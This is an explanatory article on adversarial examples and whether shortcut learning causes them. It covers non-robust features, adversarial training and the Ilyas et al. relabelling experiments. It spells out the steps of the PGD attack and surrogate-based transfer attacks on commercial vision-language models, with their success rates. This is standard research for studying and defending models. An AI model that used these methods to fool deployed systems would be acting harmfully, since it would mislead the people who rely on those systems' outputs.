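# Whether shortcut learning causes adversarial vulnerability, and whether adversarial examples also mislead people

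## Adversarial examples and shortcut learning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases are images. A photograph and its altered copy can look identical to a person, while an image classifier (a program that assigns pictures to categories) labels the original "dog" and the copy "truck". *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites Szegedy and colleagues (2014) and Goodfellow and colleagues (2015) for this observation.

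Shortcut learning is a model's tendency to rely on a cue that predicts the right answer in its training data but that its designers did not want it to learn. For example, a network that recognises cows by the grass around them does well on cows in fields but fails on a cow on a beach. Some researchers regard adversarial examples as one consequence of shortcut learning, while others trace them to different causes.

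### What a classifier computes

A computer represents a colour image as a list of numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Programs usually scale these values to between 0 and 1. The networks that Reznik and colleagues studied take images of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. A classifier turns this list into one score per category. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used in much of this research, has 1,000 categories, so the network produces 1,000 scores. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the category with the highest probability is the answer.

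The network's layers turn the pixels into scores. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

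### Perturbation budgets

Researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε, before an attack begins, because changing the model's answer would prove nothing if the attacker could repaint the whole picture. If x is the original image and δ is the perturbation, the attacker may submit any x + δ for which the size of δ is at most ε.

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may move every value in the image up or down by up to about 3% of the full range. Image files typically store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so 8/255 is a change of eight levels. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). It limits the change to the image as a whole, so the attacker can alter many values a little or a few values a lot.

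There is no simple conversion between the two budgets. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in total. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that researchers commonly set for the same images. On the 0–255 scale, that budget allows a change of a little over two levels per value if spread evenly, or 127 levels if confined to a single value.

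Neither norm directly measures visibility. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change thousands of pixel values by large amounts, but hardly anyone would notice.

### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear classifier takes an image of 10,000 pixels, each with one brightness value, and computes a score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … , where every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. It labels the image "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Changing a single pixel's brightness by 0.03 moves the score by only 0.0003.

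An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.03 and lower every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then raises the score, for a total increase of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel. A sum of n terms of equal size and random sign typically grows with √n instead of n, so the score moves by about √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.03. The two perturbations are the same size under either norm, but the attacker's has about a hundred times the effect.

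Whether a shift of 3 is large depends on how much scores vary among ordinary images. If pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the scores would also have a standard deviation of about 0.25, and a shift of 3 would be about 12 times that. Pixels in real photographs are correlated, so the actual spread depends on how the weights align with those correlations.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move a linear score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A perturbation of the same size with random signs moves it by only about ε times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This is why a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail under an adversarial perturbation of the same size. It does not explain why training would produce vulnerable weights.

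### How an attacker finds the perturbation

A deep network is not linear, but very close to a given image it usually behaves almost as if it were. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels then takes the place of the weights: for each value in the image, it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. Anyone with access to the network can compute this gradient by the same calculation that training uses, holding the weights fixed. Because the approximation holds only nearby, the attacker takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Researchers call the method projected gradient descent (PGD). Under an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

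1. Start from the original image, usually with a little random noise added inside the budget.
2. Run the current image xₜ through the network and compute the gradient of the loss.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign: xₜ + α · sign(gradient).
4. Project the result back into the budget. Any value that now lies more than ε from its original goes back to the limit, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back into the valid range.
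5. Return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker typically divides the gradient by its length instead of taking the sign of each entry, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer than that.

These steps describe an untargeted attack, which raises the loss for the correct label and succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and lowers the loss for that label, so the plus sign in step 3 becomes a minus. Targeted attacks are harder because only one wrong answer counts as a success.

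A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better search might have found a perturbation that PGD missed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on a network's real robustness. To tighten the bound, researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: untargeted PGD, targeted PGD, a targeted version of Fast Adaptive Boundary, and Square Attack, which needs no gradients (*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, 2026). One network in the study by Reznik and colleagues classified 46.5% of images correctly under 100 steps of PGD, but 42.2% under AutoAttack.

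### Transfer between models

PGD requires the network's weights, which the owners of commercial systems keep secret. Attackers can often do without them because a perturbation made against one model frequently misleads another with different weights, or even a different design. This is called transfer. The attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights are public, and submits the perturbed image to the target.

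Transfer is far from guaranteed, since a perturbation can fit the quirks of its surrogate too closely. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Attack to Fool Them All* that attackers usually address this by optimising against several surrogates at once and against randomly cropped or otherwise varied copies of the image. This favours perturbations that do not depend on any single model.

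The same approach works on vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and reply in text. These models have no fixed list of categories, so the attacker chooses a second picture as the target and adjusts the first, within the budget, until the surrogates represent the two similarly.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, for which Reznik and colleagues cite Madry and colleagues (2018). Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst perturbation within the budget:

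min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner maximization, an attacker looks for the perturbation of image x that most raises the loss for its label y, given the current weights. The defender changes the weights in the outer minimization so that even this perturbed image receives the right label. In practice, training alternates between the two. For each batch of images, the training program runs a few steps of PGD against the current network, then updates the weights on the perturbed images. It must compute new perturbations each time because an update that fixes the old ones may leave the network vulnerable to others.

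With three PGD steps per image, as in the networks that Reznik and colleagues tested, each update in adversarial training takes roughly four times the computation of an ordinary one. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) identifies this extra computation as a main obstacle to using larger models and datasets. Adversarial training also does not guarantee robustness, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Its objective covers only perturbations within the chosen norm and budget.

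### Where vulnerability stands in 2026

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack and under any stronger attack researchers have reported. The table compares the best defended models in RobustBench's downloadable collection with standard networks, which had no adversarial training.

| Test | Standard network, clean images | Standard network, under attack | Best defended network, clean images | Best defended network, under attack |
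|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 76.52% | 0.00% | 78.62% | 59.68% |

A standard network gets every image wrong under attack. The best defended ImageNet network does far better, but an attacker can still make it misclassify about a quarter of the images it gets right when they are clean. A defended network from 2019 in the same collection scores 29.22% under attack, so accuracy under attack has roughly doubled since then, partly because networks are larger. The CIFAR-10 record under the ℓ∞ budget also relied on 300 million extra synthetic training images.

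Progress on the leaderboard has since stopped. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the leaderboard's newest model dates from 2024 and calculated a mean accuracy under AutoAttack of 46.69% across its 30 defended ImageNet networks. Defended networks were also less accurate on clean images, by an average of 8.5 percentage points when Bunzel compared each with a standard network of matching design. The table doesn't show this loss because its two ImageNet networks have different designs.

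Even these figures can overstate a defence's robustness. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 model that scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but fell to 73.10% when researchers adapted the attack to an unusual component of the network. The ImageNet model that Bunzel ranks first, at 62.12%, contains the same component, and RobustBench lists it at only 58.92%. A similar adapted attack probably explains the gap.

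Current vision-language models are also vulnerable, even to attackers who cannot see their weights. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) used public models to make targeted perturbations with a budget of 16/255, then submitted the images to three commercial systems. They counted an attack as successful if another language model judged that the system's caption for the perturbed image resembled its caption for the target image. On ImageNet photographs, the attack succeeded on 36.8% of image pairs for GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% for Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. Success rates were lower for all three on ObjectNet, another photograph collection, ranging from 17.3% to 49.6%.

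The attack by Nie and colleagues had an average success rate of 77.1% on ten somewhat older commercial models, also at 16/255. The two studies used different images and target models, so their percentages can't be used to rank the models. Two earlier attacks succeeded only 2.1% and 0.6% of the time on the same ten models, which suggests that resisting a published attack is weak evidence that a system is robust. Nie and colleagues also had two models reason more before answering, but this did not reliably protect them.

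Attack success depends heavily on the perturbation budget. When Nie and colleagues halved the budget to 8/255, success on six of the commercial models fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. Shahgir and colleagues saw a steeper drop on six open models, from 61.6% to 22.5% for one existing attack. The halved budget is still twice the 4/255 used by the ImageNet leaderboard.

### Shortcut learning

Research on shortcuts starts from a different kind of failure, in which nobody has tampered with the image. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe it in terms of decision rules. A decision rule is the relation between input and output that a trained network implements, whatever its designers had in mind. They sort these rules into four groups, each contained in the one before:

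1. **All possible rules.** Most of them do not solve the task even on the training images.
2. **Rules that solve the training data.** Some of these fail on new images of the same kind. This is overfitting.
3. **Rules that also solve new data of the same kind.** Benchmarks normally test for this, by setting aside a random part of the data before training. Statisticians call such test data independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.).
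4. **The intended solution.** It also works on data that differ systematically from the training set, or out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) data.

A shortcut is a rule that passes the usual test but fails when conditions change.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a small experiment. They trained a three-layer fully connected network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement. When the researchers removed the link between position and category, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position rather than shape.

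At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. A person would choose shape, but nothing in the training images marks shape as the correct choice. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on human expectations. The network's design also affects which rule it can learn. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position in the image, could not have taken the location shortcut.

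Less artificial cases follow the same pattern. One classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Animals can also rely on shortcuts. Rats in one experiment navigated a maze by smelling the paint, although they had seemed to be using subtle differences in colour.

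Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to two sources, the data and the training objective. The data must contain a feature that correlates with the category, as when most photographs of cows also show grass. The objective must also allow the network to rely on that feature. A classifier only has to separate the categories, so it can use any feature that does so, even a single attribute of the object, such as its texture, or in extreme cases a single pixel. In their view, larger datasets do not remove the problem because systematic biases persist at scale.

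The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, an essay by three of the same researchers, counts adversarial examples among the symptoms of shortcut learning. The examples above do not establish that link alone. An attacker limited to perturbations of 4/255 could not turn a cow's grassy background into a beach, which would change most of the picture, or move a star to another corner. For shortcuts to explain adversarial examples, networks must also rely on cues so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them, which researchers call non-robust features. One candidate, according to Geirhos and colleagues, is fine, high-frequency patterns that help predict the label and are almost invisible to people.

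## What it means to say that shortcuts cause adversarial vulnerability

Whether shortcuts cause adversarial vulnerability depends partly on what counts as a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field has no unified definition and list three in current use. A shortcut may be a feature that works on familiar data but fails when conditions change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, or a feature that a small perturbation can reverse. These properties differ, so evidence that networks rely on features with one of them does not show that they rely on features with another.

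### Three definitions

Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what the model's designers intended. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a classifier that sorts photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. Using the background is a shortcut if the task is to judge by the bird, but if the task is to judge by habitat, using the bird is the shortcut.

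**Spurious feature.** In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one that arises by chance or because a third factor drives both variables. For example, the tidal range and the brightness of the night are correlated because both follow the phase of the moon. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) points out that this relationship is stable enough to be useful for prediction. A spurious feature is therefore not always a shortcut.

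Machine learning researchers rarely use "spurious" in its causal sense. Of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang classified, only 12 relied on that meaning. Far more called a correlation spurious because it did not generalise (126) or was irrelevant to the task (104). Others called it spurious because it was harmful (80) or because a person would not use it (53).

**Non-robust feature.** The standard definition comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. There are two categories, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

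E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data distribution. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Here Δ(x) is the set of perturbations the attacker may apply to x, and "inf" is the lowest value those perturbations can produce. A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, which means an attacker can make its average correlation with the label negative.

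The calculation is simple when the feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, f(x) = aᵀx / σ, where a is the list of weights and σ is the standard deviation of aᵀx. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that its average correlation under attack is

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε‖a‖∗ / σ

‖a‖∗ is the sum of the absolute weights for an ℓ∞ budget and the ordinary length of a for an ℓ2 budget. The term after the minus sign is the largest shift an attacker can cause, measured in the feature's standard deviations. Suppose a feature has a correlation of 0.6 with the label. If the attacker can shift it by 0.2, a correlation of 0.4 remains and the feature is robust, but if the attacker can shift it by 1.5, the correlation falls to −0.9 and the feature is non-robust. Any such feature becomes non-robust if the budget is large enough.

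Nothing in these formulas refers to changed conditions, causes or human intentions.

### Four test cases

The table applies the three definitions to four hypothetical cases.

| Case | Shortcut? | Spurious (non-causal)? | Non-robust under a small budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass behind a cow | Yes | Yes | No |
| One white marker pixel | Yes | Yes | Not under ℓ∞, but yes if the attacker may repaint a pixel |
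| A faint texture on every cow | No | No | Yes |
| The most accurate rule for two simple classes | No | No | Yes |

A network that recognises cows by the grass around them is using a shortcut. A cow's characteristics determine both its label and where it usually lives, so the grass and the label share a cause, but neither produces the other. A small perturbation cannot remove a meadow from an image. The network might detect grass through fine pixel patterns that an attacker can erase, but then the non-robust feature is the pattern, not the grass. *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) suggests that reliance on backgrounds and colours may lead to adversarial vulnerability, but this also requires the network to detect them through patterns that a small perturbation can erase.

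Reliance on backgrounds can even increase as networks become more robust. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested networks on ImageNet-9, a collection of images that show objects on backgrounds taken either from the same category or at random. They measured how much accuracy dropped from same-category backgrounds to random ones. Nine of ten networks with ℓ2 adversarial training and five of ten with ℓ∞ adversarial training had a larger drop than standard networks. For one ℓ2 network, the drop was 18.9% of its accuracy, compared with 9.7% for its standard counterpart.

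Suppose half the training images show cows, and one corner pixel is white in those images and black in all the others. Let f be the brightness of that pixel, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Its correlation with the label is 1. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker can move f by only about 0.06, which leaves a correlation of 0.94, so the feature is robust. An attacker who may change one pixel by any amount can reverse it. If the pixel were only three levels brighter than normal in the cow images, on the 0–255 scale, the 8/255 budget would be enough to reverse the feature.

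Suppose every cow's coat, in every country and every kind of light, has a faint texture that changes pixel values by two levels, and no other animal has it. A rule based on this texture works on beaches as well as in fields, so it is not a shortcut. The texture is also part of the animal, so its link to the label is not spurious. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still replace it with another animal's texture.

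Some researchers would still call this texture a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues count such fine patterns among shortcut features, and they describe adversarial attacks as tests on worst-case out-of-distribution data. If an attack counts as a change in conditions, every non-robust feature that a network relies on is a shortcut by definition. The claim that shortcuts cause adversarial vulnerability then means little more than that networks fail under attack because they use rules that fail under attack. To be informative, the claim needs a definition of shortcuts that does not refer to attacks.

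Li and colleagues' definition of a shortcut is too broad to show whether shortcuts cause adversarial vulnerability. They call one feature a shortcut relative to another if the model's mistaken reliance on the first is stronger than on the second. They prove that, if a fully correct feature exists, every classifier with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has a shortcut in this sense. Finding one in a vulnerable network would therefore not be evidence that it caused the vulnerability.

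Even the most accurate possible rule can be fragile. Suppose two classes differ in two independent measurements, both with bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The most accurate rule weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives the score s = 4x₁ + 800x₂. A typical member of the positive class scores 4 + 16 = 20. Lowering x₂ by 0.03 reduces the score to −4, which changes the predicted class.

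This rule uses only real differences between the classes. Ignoring x₂ would make it much harder to attack but raise its error rate from about four in a million to 2.3%. Ilyas and colleagues analyse the general Gaussian case and trace the vulnerability to a mismatch between two kinds of distance. The attacker's budget limits the ordinary length of a change to the input, while the classifier measures differences relative to how much the data vary in each direction. For a fixed total variance, vulnerability is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction.

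### Two objections to the definition of a non-robust feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of non-robust features is vacuous, because under it every data distribution has them. For every robust feature, he argues, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data.

To construct such a feature, take a robust feature f and let f′ equal f on every image that the distribution can produce and −f on every other image. The two never differ on real data, so they are equally useful, and the data alone cannot rule out f′. But if the attacker can always move an image slightly outside the distribution, f′ changes sign there and is non-robust.

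Having non-robust features in this formal sense therefore does not distinguish one dataset from another. The substantive question is whether networks learn these features and whether attacks exploit them.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) do not directly address the charge of vacuity in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*. They do concede that a dataset can contain non-robust features that generalise well but that not every model learns, and that some of these may be learnable only by certain architectures. Their case rests on experiments in which networks trained on adversarially perturbed images with seemingly wrong labels learned to classify ordinary images. These results do not fix the definition, but they are evidence about what networks learn.

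Goh's objection concerns what makes a feature non-robust. He first looked for useful, non-robust features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. None of the main directions in which the images varied was clearly both useful and non-robust, but he could construct such features in two ways.

One was to add up many non-robust features that each predict the label weakly but together predict it well. Goh considers this closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

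The other, which Goh calls cross-contamination, was to mix a robust, useful feature g with a non-robust, useless feature h. Suppose g has a correlation of 0.75 with the label, and h is unrelated to either. The mixture f = 0.8g + 0.6h has a correlation of 0.6 with the label, so it is useful. If an attacker can shift h by three standard deviations without changing g, f moves by 1.8, and its correlation under attack is at most −1.2. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, even though all its predictive power comes from g and the attack changes only h.

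Contaminated features matter because attacking them reverses no predictive pattern, although the definition suggests that it does. Engstrom and colleagues accept that their framework allows such features, but argue that their experiments rule them out as the explanation. If the perturbations had changed only h, g would still have matched each image's original category. A network trained on the new, wrong labels would then have learned to link g to the wrong categories and failed on ordinary images. The network in the experiments classified many of them correctly. Goh agrees that the experiments can distinguish the two kinds of feature, but says that finding a concise definition that does so is still an open problem.

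### The argument and its premises

The case for shortcuts as a cause of adversarial vulnerability has four premises:

1. The training data contain cues that predict the label but that the designers did not intend the model to use.
2. Training makes networks rely on some of these cues.
3. An attacker can reverse some of the cues with changes that leave the object the same to people.
4. Actual attacks work by reversing them.

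A stronger version adds a fifth:

5. Without this reliance, there would be no adversarial examples.

The first two premises have considerable support. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues report in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that which features a network uses depends on how well they predict the label and how easily the network can extract them. Li and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with their category. The networks learned the colour quickly, and the digit itself became dominant only later. Steinmann and colleagues add that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones.

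Shallow and deep layers of a network both contribute to its reliance on shortcuts. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shallow layers do so mostly by encoding spurious features, and deep layers mostly by losing the intended ones.

Much of this evidence concerns cues that people can easily see, such as colours and backgrounds. The argument requires the same cue to satisfy all four premises. Grass, for example, satisfies the first two but not the third. Faint patterns are more likely to satisfy the third, but researchers must then show that networks rely on them.

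Premise 4 could be false even if the first three were true. Engstrom and colleagues describe a hypothetical classifier that gives a large weight to a feature that is useless on natural images. An attacker can change the classifier's output by making that feature slightly positive or negative. This would be an adversarial bug, because the attack exploits a flaw in one trained model rather than a predictive pattern in the data. The classifier could also rely on shortcuts that the attack does not use.

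Not every predictive pattern is a shortcut. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability to "well-generalizing features", meaning features that help classify new images from the same distribution. These include shortcuts, but also the faint texture that works everywhere. Showing that attacks reverse predictive patterns therefore supports premise 4 only if those patterns are unintended cues. To count as shortcuts, they must also fail under some natural change in conditions, such as a different camera or location.

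### A cause, the main cause or the only cause

Premises 1 to 4 support the claim that shortcuts are *a* cause of adversarial vulnerability. A well-established example is enough to show this. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos and colleagues claim only that adversarial examples can "at least partly" be interpreted as a consequence of shortcut learning.

Ilyas and colleagues use stronger language, calling vulnerability a "direct result" of networks' sensitivity to non-robust features. But they add in a footnote that their findings do not exclude other causes. Engstrom and colleagues later clarified that they did not mean that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the dataset is solely responsible. Their main point was that fixing bugs would not be enough, because networks would still learn useful features that attackers can reverse.

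Individual examples cannot settle whether shortcuts are the *main* cause of adversarial vulnerability, because that depends on how much of the vulnerability they cause. To measure this, researchers would have to remove the reliance on shortcuts, leave everything else unchanged and see how much vulnerability remained at a given limit on perturbation size. Adversarial training reduces vulnerability, but it cannot serve as this test because it changes many features at once and, as Moayeri and colleagues found, can increase reliance on backgrounds.

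Some researchers come close to calling shortcuts the *only* cause. Geirhos and two of his co-authors go further in their essay in The Gradient than in their paper, treating adversarial examples, biased models and several other failures as instances of one phenomenon, shortcut learning. In *CausalAdv*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) call networks' focus on spurious correlations "the origin of adversarial vulnerability".

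Zhang and colleagues start from a causal diagram in which two independent factors, content and style, produce an image, but only content determines the label. Style can still become informative about the label once the image is known. If an animal looks dark in a photograph, learning that the light was bright makes it more likely that its coat is dark. A network can learn such associations, and Zhang and colleagues argue that attackers exploit them.

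Their argument assumes that perturbations affect only style and other factors irrelevant to the label. They justify this by saying that people are immune to adversarial attacks, so the perturbations cannot have changed anything relevant to the task. If the same perturbations also influence people, this justification fails.

Moayeri and colleagues say the view that adversarial vulnerability stems from spurious correlations is incomplete, though they acknowledge that the features they studied may differ from those blamed in earlier work. In Nakkiran's more direct counterexample, a network became vulnerable while learning to tell nearly all-black images from nearly all-white ones. If the network used no shortcut, premise 5 is false, but premises 1 to 4 could still be true of networks trained on photographs.

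## Evidence that attacks exploit predictive patterns in the data

If shortcuts cause adversarial vulnerability, training must make networks rely on fragile cues (premise 2), and attacks must work by reversing those cues (premise 4). The main evidence for both comes from experiments in which Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on altered images, many with labels that looked wrong. An earlier mathematical example by several of the same researchers shows why training might favour fragile cues.

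### A task that rewards fragile features

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, describe an artificial task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has one robust feature and d weak ones. The robust feature equals the label with probability p and has the opposite sign otherwise. The weak features are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03.

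The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the mean at 0.03y but reduces the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so the mean lies three standard deviations from zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the robust feature.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 cannot change the sign of the robust feature, which is always +1 or −1. But the attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which moves its mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The weak features then look exactly as they would if the input belonged to the other category, and their average predicts the correct label only about 0.1% of the time.

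No classifier can escape this problem and stay highly accurate. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's accuracy on clean inputs is at least 1 − r, its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack with ε ≥ 2η is at most

p / (1 − p) × r

With p = 0.95, accuracy under attack is at most 19r, where r is the error rate on clean inputs. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on clean inputs can reach at most 76%.

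This is because the robust feature contradicts the weak ones in only 5% of clean inputs, and in those cases the weak features are correct. A classifier with a 1% error rate can therefore follow the robust feature in at most a fifth of them. Under attack, the weak features always come from the wrong category's distribution, so the robust feature contradicts them 95% of the time. The classifier must then follow the robust feature to be correct, but it does so in at most a fifth of these cases, so its accuracy under attack is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%.

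More training data would not help, because the conflict comes from the data distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues also show that ordinary training favors accuracy over robustness. When the weak features are slightly more informative (η of at least 4/√d), a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, is more than 99% accurate on clean inputs and less than 1% accurate under attack. Adversarial training stops the same classifier from using the weak features, and its accuracy is then 95% with or without an attack.

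The trade-off depends on the assumption that no feature is both robust and almost perfectly predictive. Photographs may well contain such features, since people recognise objects accurately and reliably. But even when such features exist, training can favour fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues give an example in which standard training finds an accurate but fragile classifier, although a perfectly accurate and robust one exists.

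Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. The standard classifier gave some weight to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave them none. Standard training also produced a robust classifier when it was limited to pixels with relatively strong correlations. As the researchers added more weakly correlated pixels, accuracy on clean images rose and robustness fell.

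*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves a related result for neural networks. When data contain both robust and non-robust features in a particular structure, standard training mainly learns the non-robust features. These proofs assume the data's structure and do not show that collections of photographs have it.

### Filtering the training images

Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by changing the training images but not the training method. They reasoned that if non-robust features in the data make networks vulnerable, a network trained on images without those features should be more robust, even without adversarial training.

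Nobody can list a photograph's non-robust features and delete them, so the researchers used an adversarially trained network as a filter. They built their robust dataset as follows:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and record its representation in the adversarially trained network, meaning the values in the last layer before the scores.
2. Pick another training image at random, such as a ship.
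3. Adjust the ship's pixels by gradient descent, over 1,000 steps, until the network represents it almost as it represents the dog.
4. Label the result "dog" and add it to the new training set.

The random starting image matters because its own features are unrelated to the new label, so only the features that the filter network uses should predict that label. This assumes that adjusting those features does not change any others, which the researchers could not check directly.

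They built a non-robust dataset the same way, but used a standard network as the filter. Each image still looks mostly like its starting image, so one that resembles a ship may be labeled "dog". The table shows how well networks trained on each dataset classified the original CIFAR-10 test images, with and without an ℓ2 attack.

| Training images | Training method | Clean images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
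|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.00% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.00% |

Standard training on the robust dataset produced a network that was much harder to attack than one trained on the original images. Up to 2,500 steps of PGD and a different attack loss lowered its accuracy under attack by no more than two percentage points, so the result was not an artefact of a weak attack. Networks with other architectures gave similar results, so the images were not simply encoding the weights of the filter network.

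Vulnerability therefore depends on the training data as well as the training method. Engstrom and colleagues use the robust dataset as a counterexample to any claim that a standard part of training, such as gradient descent or a particular architecture, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data. But the network trained on the robust dataset was still far more vulnerable than the adversarially trained one. Either the filter left some non-robust features in the images, or something else also makes networks vulnerable.

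### Learning from images with wrong labels

A different pair of datasets tests premise 4 more directly. For each CIFAR-10 training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target category and ran a targeted attack against a standard network, limiting the perturbation to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5. They gave the perturbed image the target's label. For example, a picture of a dog with a barely visible perturbation towards "cat" became a training example of a cat.

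They chose the targets in two ways. In the randomly relabelled set, every image received a random target, so what a person sees in the image doesn't predict its label. In the cyclically relabelled set, each category received the label of the next one in a fixed order, so cats were labelled as deer, deer as dogs, and so on. To a person, every label in this set is wrong, and all images from the same category have the same wrong label.

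The researchers trained networks from scratch on each set, using standard training, and tested them on ordinary, correctly labeled images. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with nine broad groups of animals.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Randomly relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Cyclically relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

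The networks trained on images whose labels looked wrong still classified CIFAR-10 images far more accurately than the 10% expected from guessing.

The new network recognised ordinary cats, which is the evidence for premise 4. The perturbations towards "cat" must have contained patterns that ordinary cat photographs also contain. If they had been adversarial bugs, exploiting flaws in the attacked network that have nothing to do with real cats, the new network could still have learned to associate them with the label "cat". But this would not have helped on the test, because ordinary photographs of cats contain no such perturbations.

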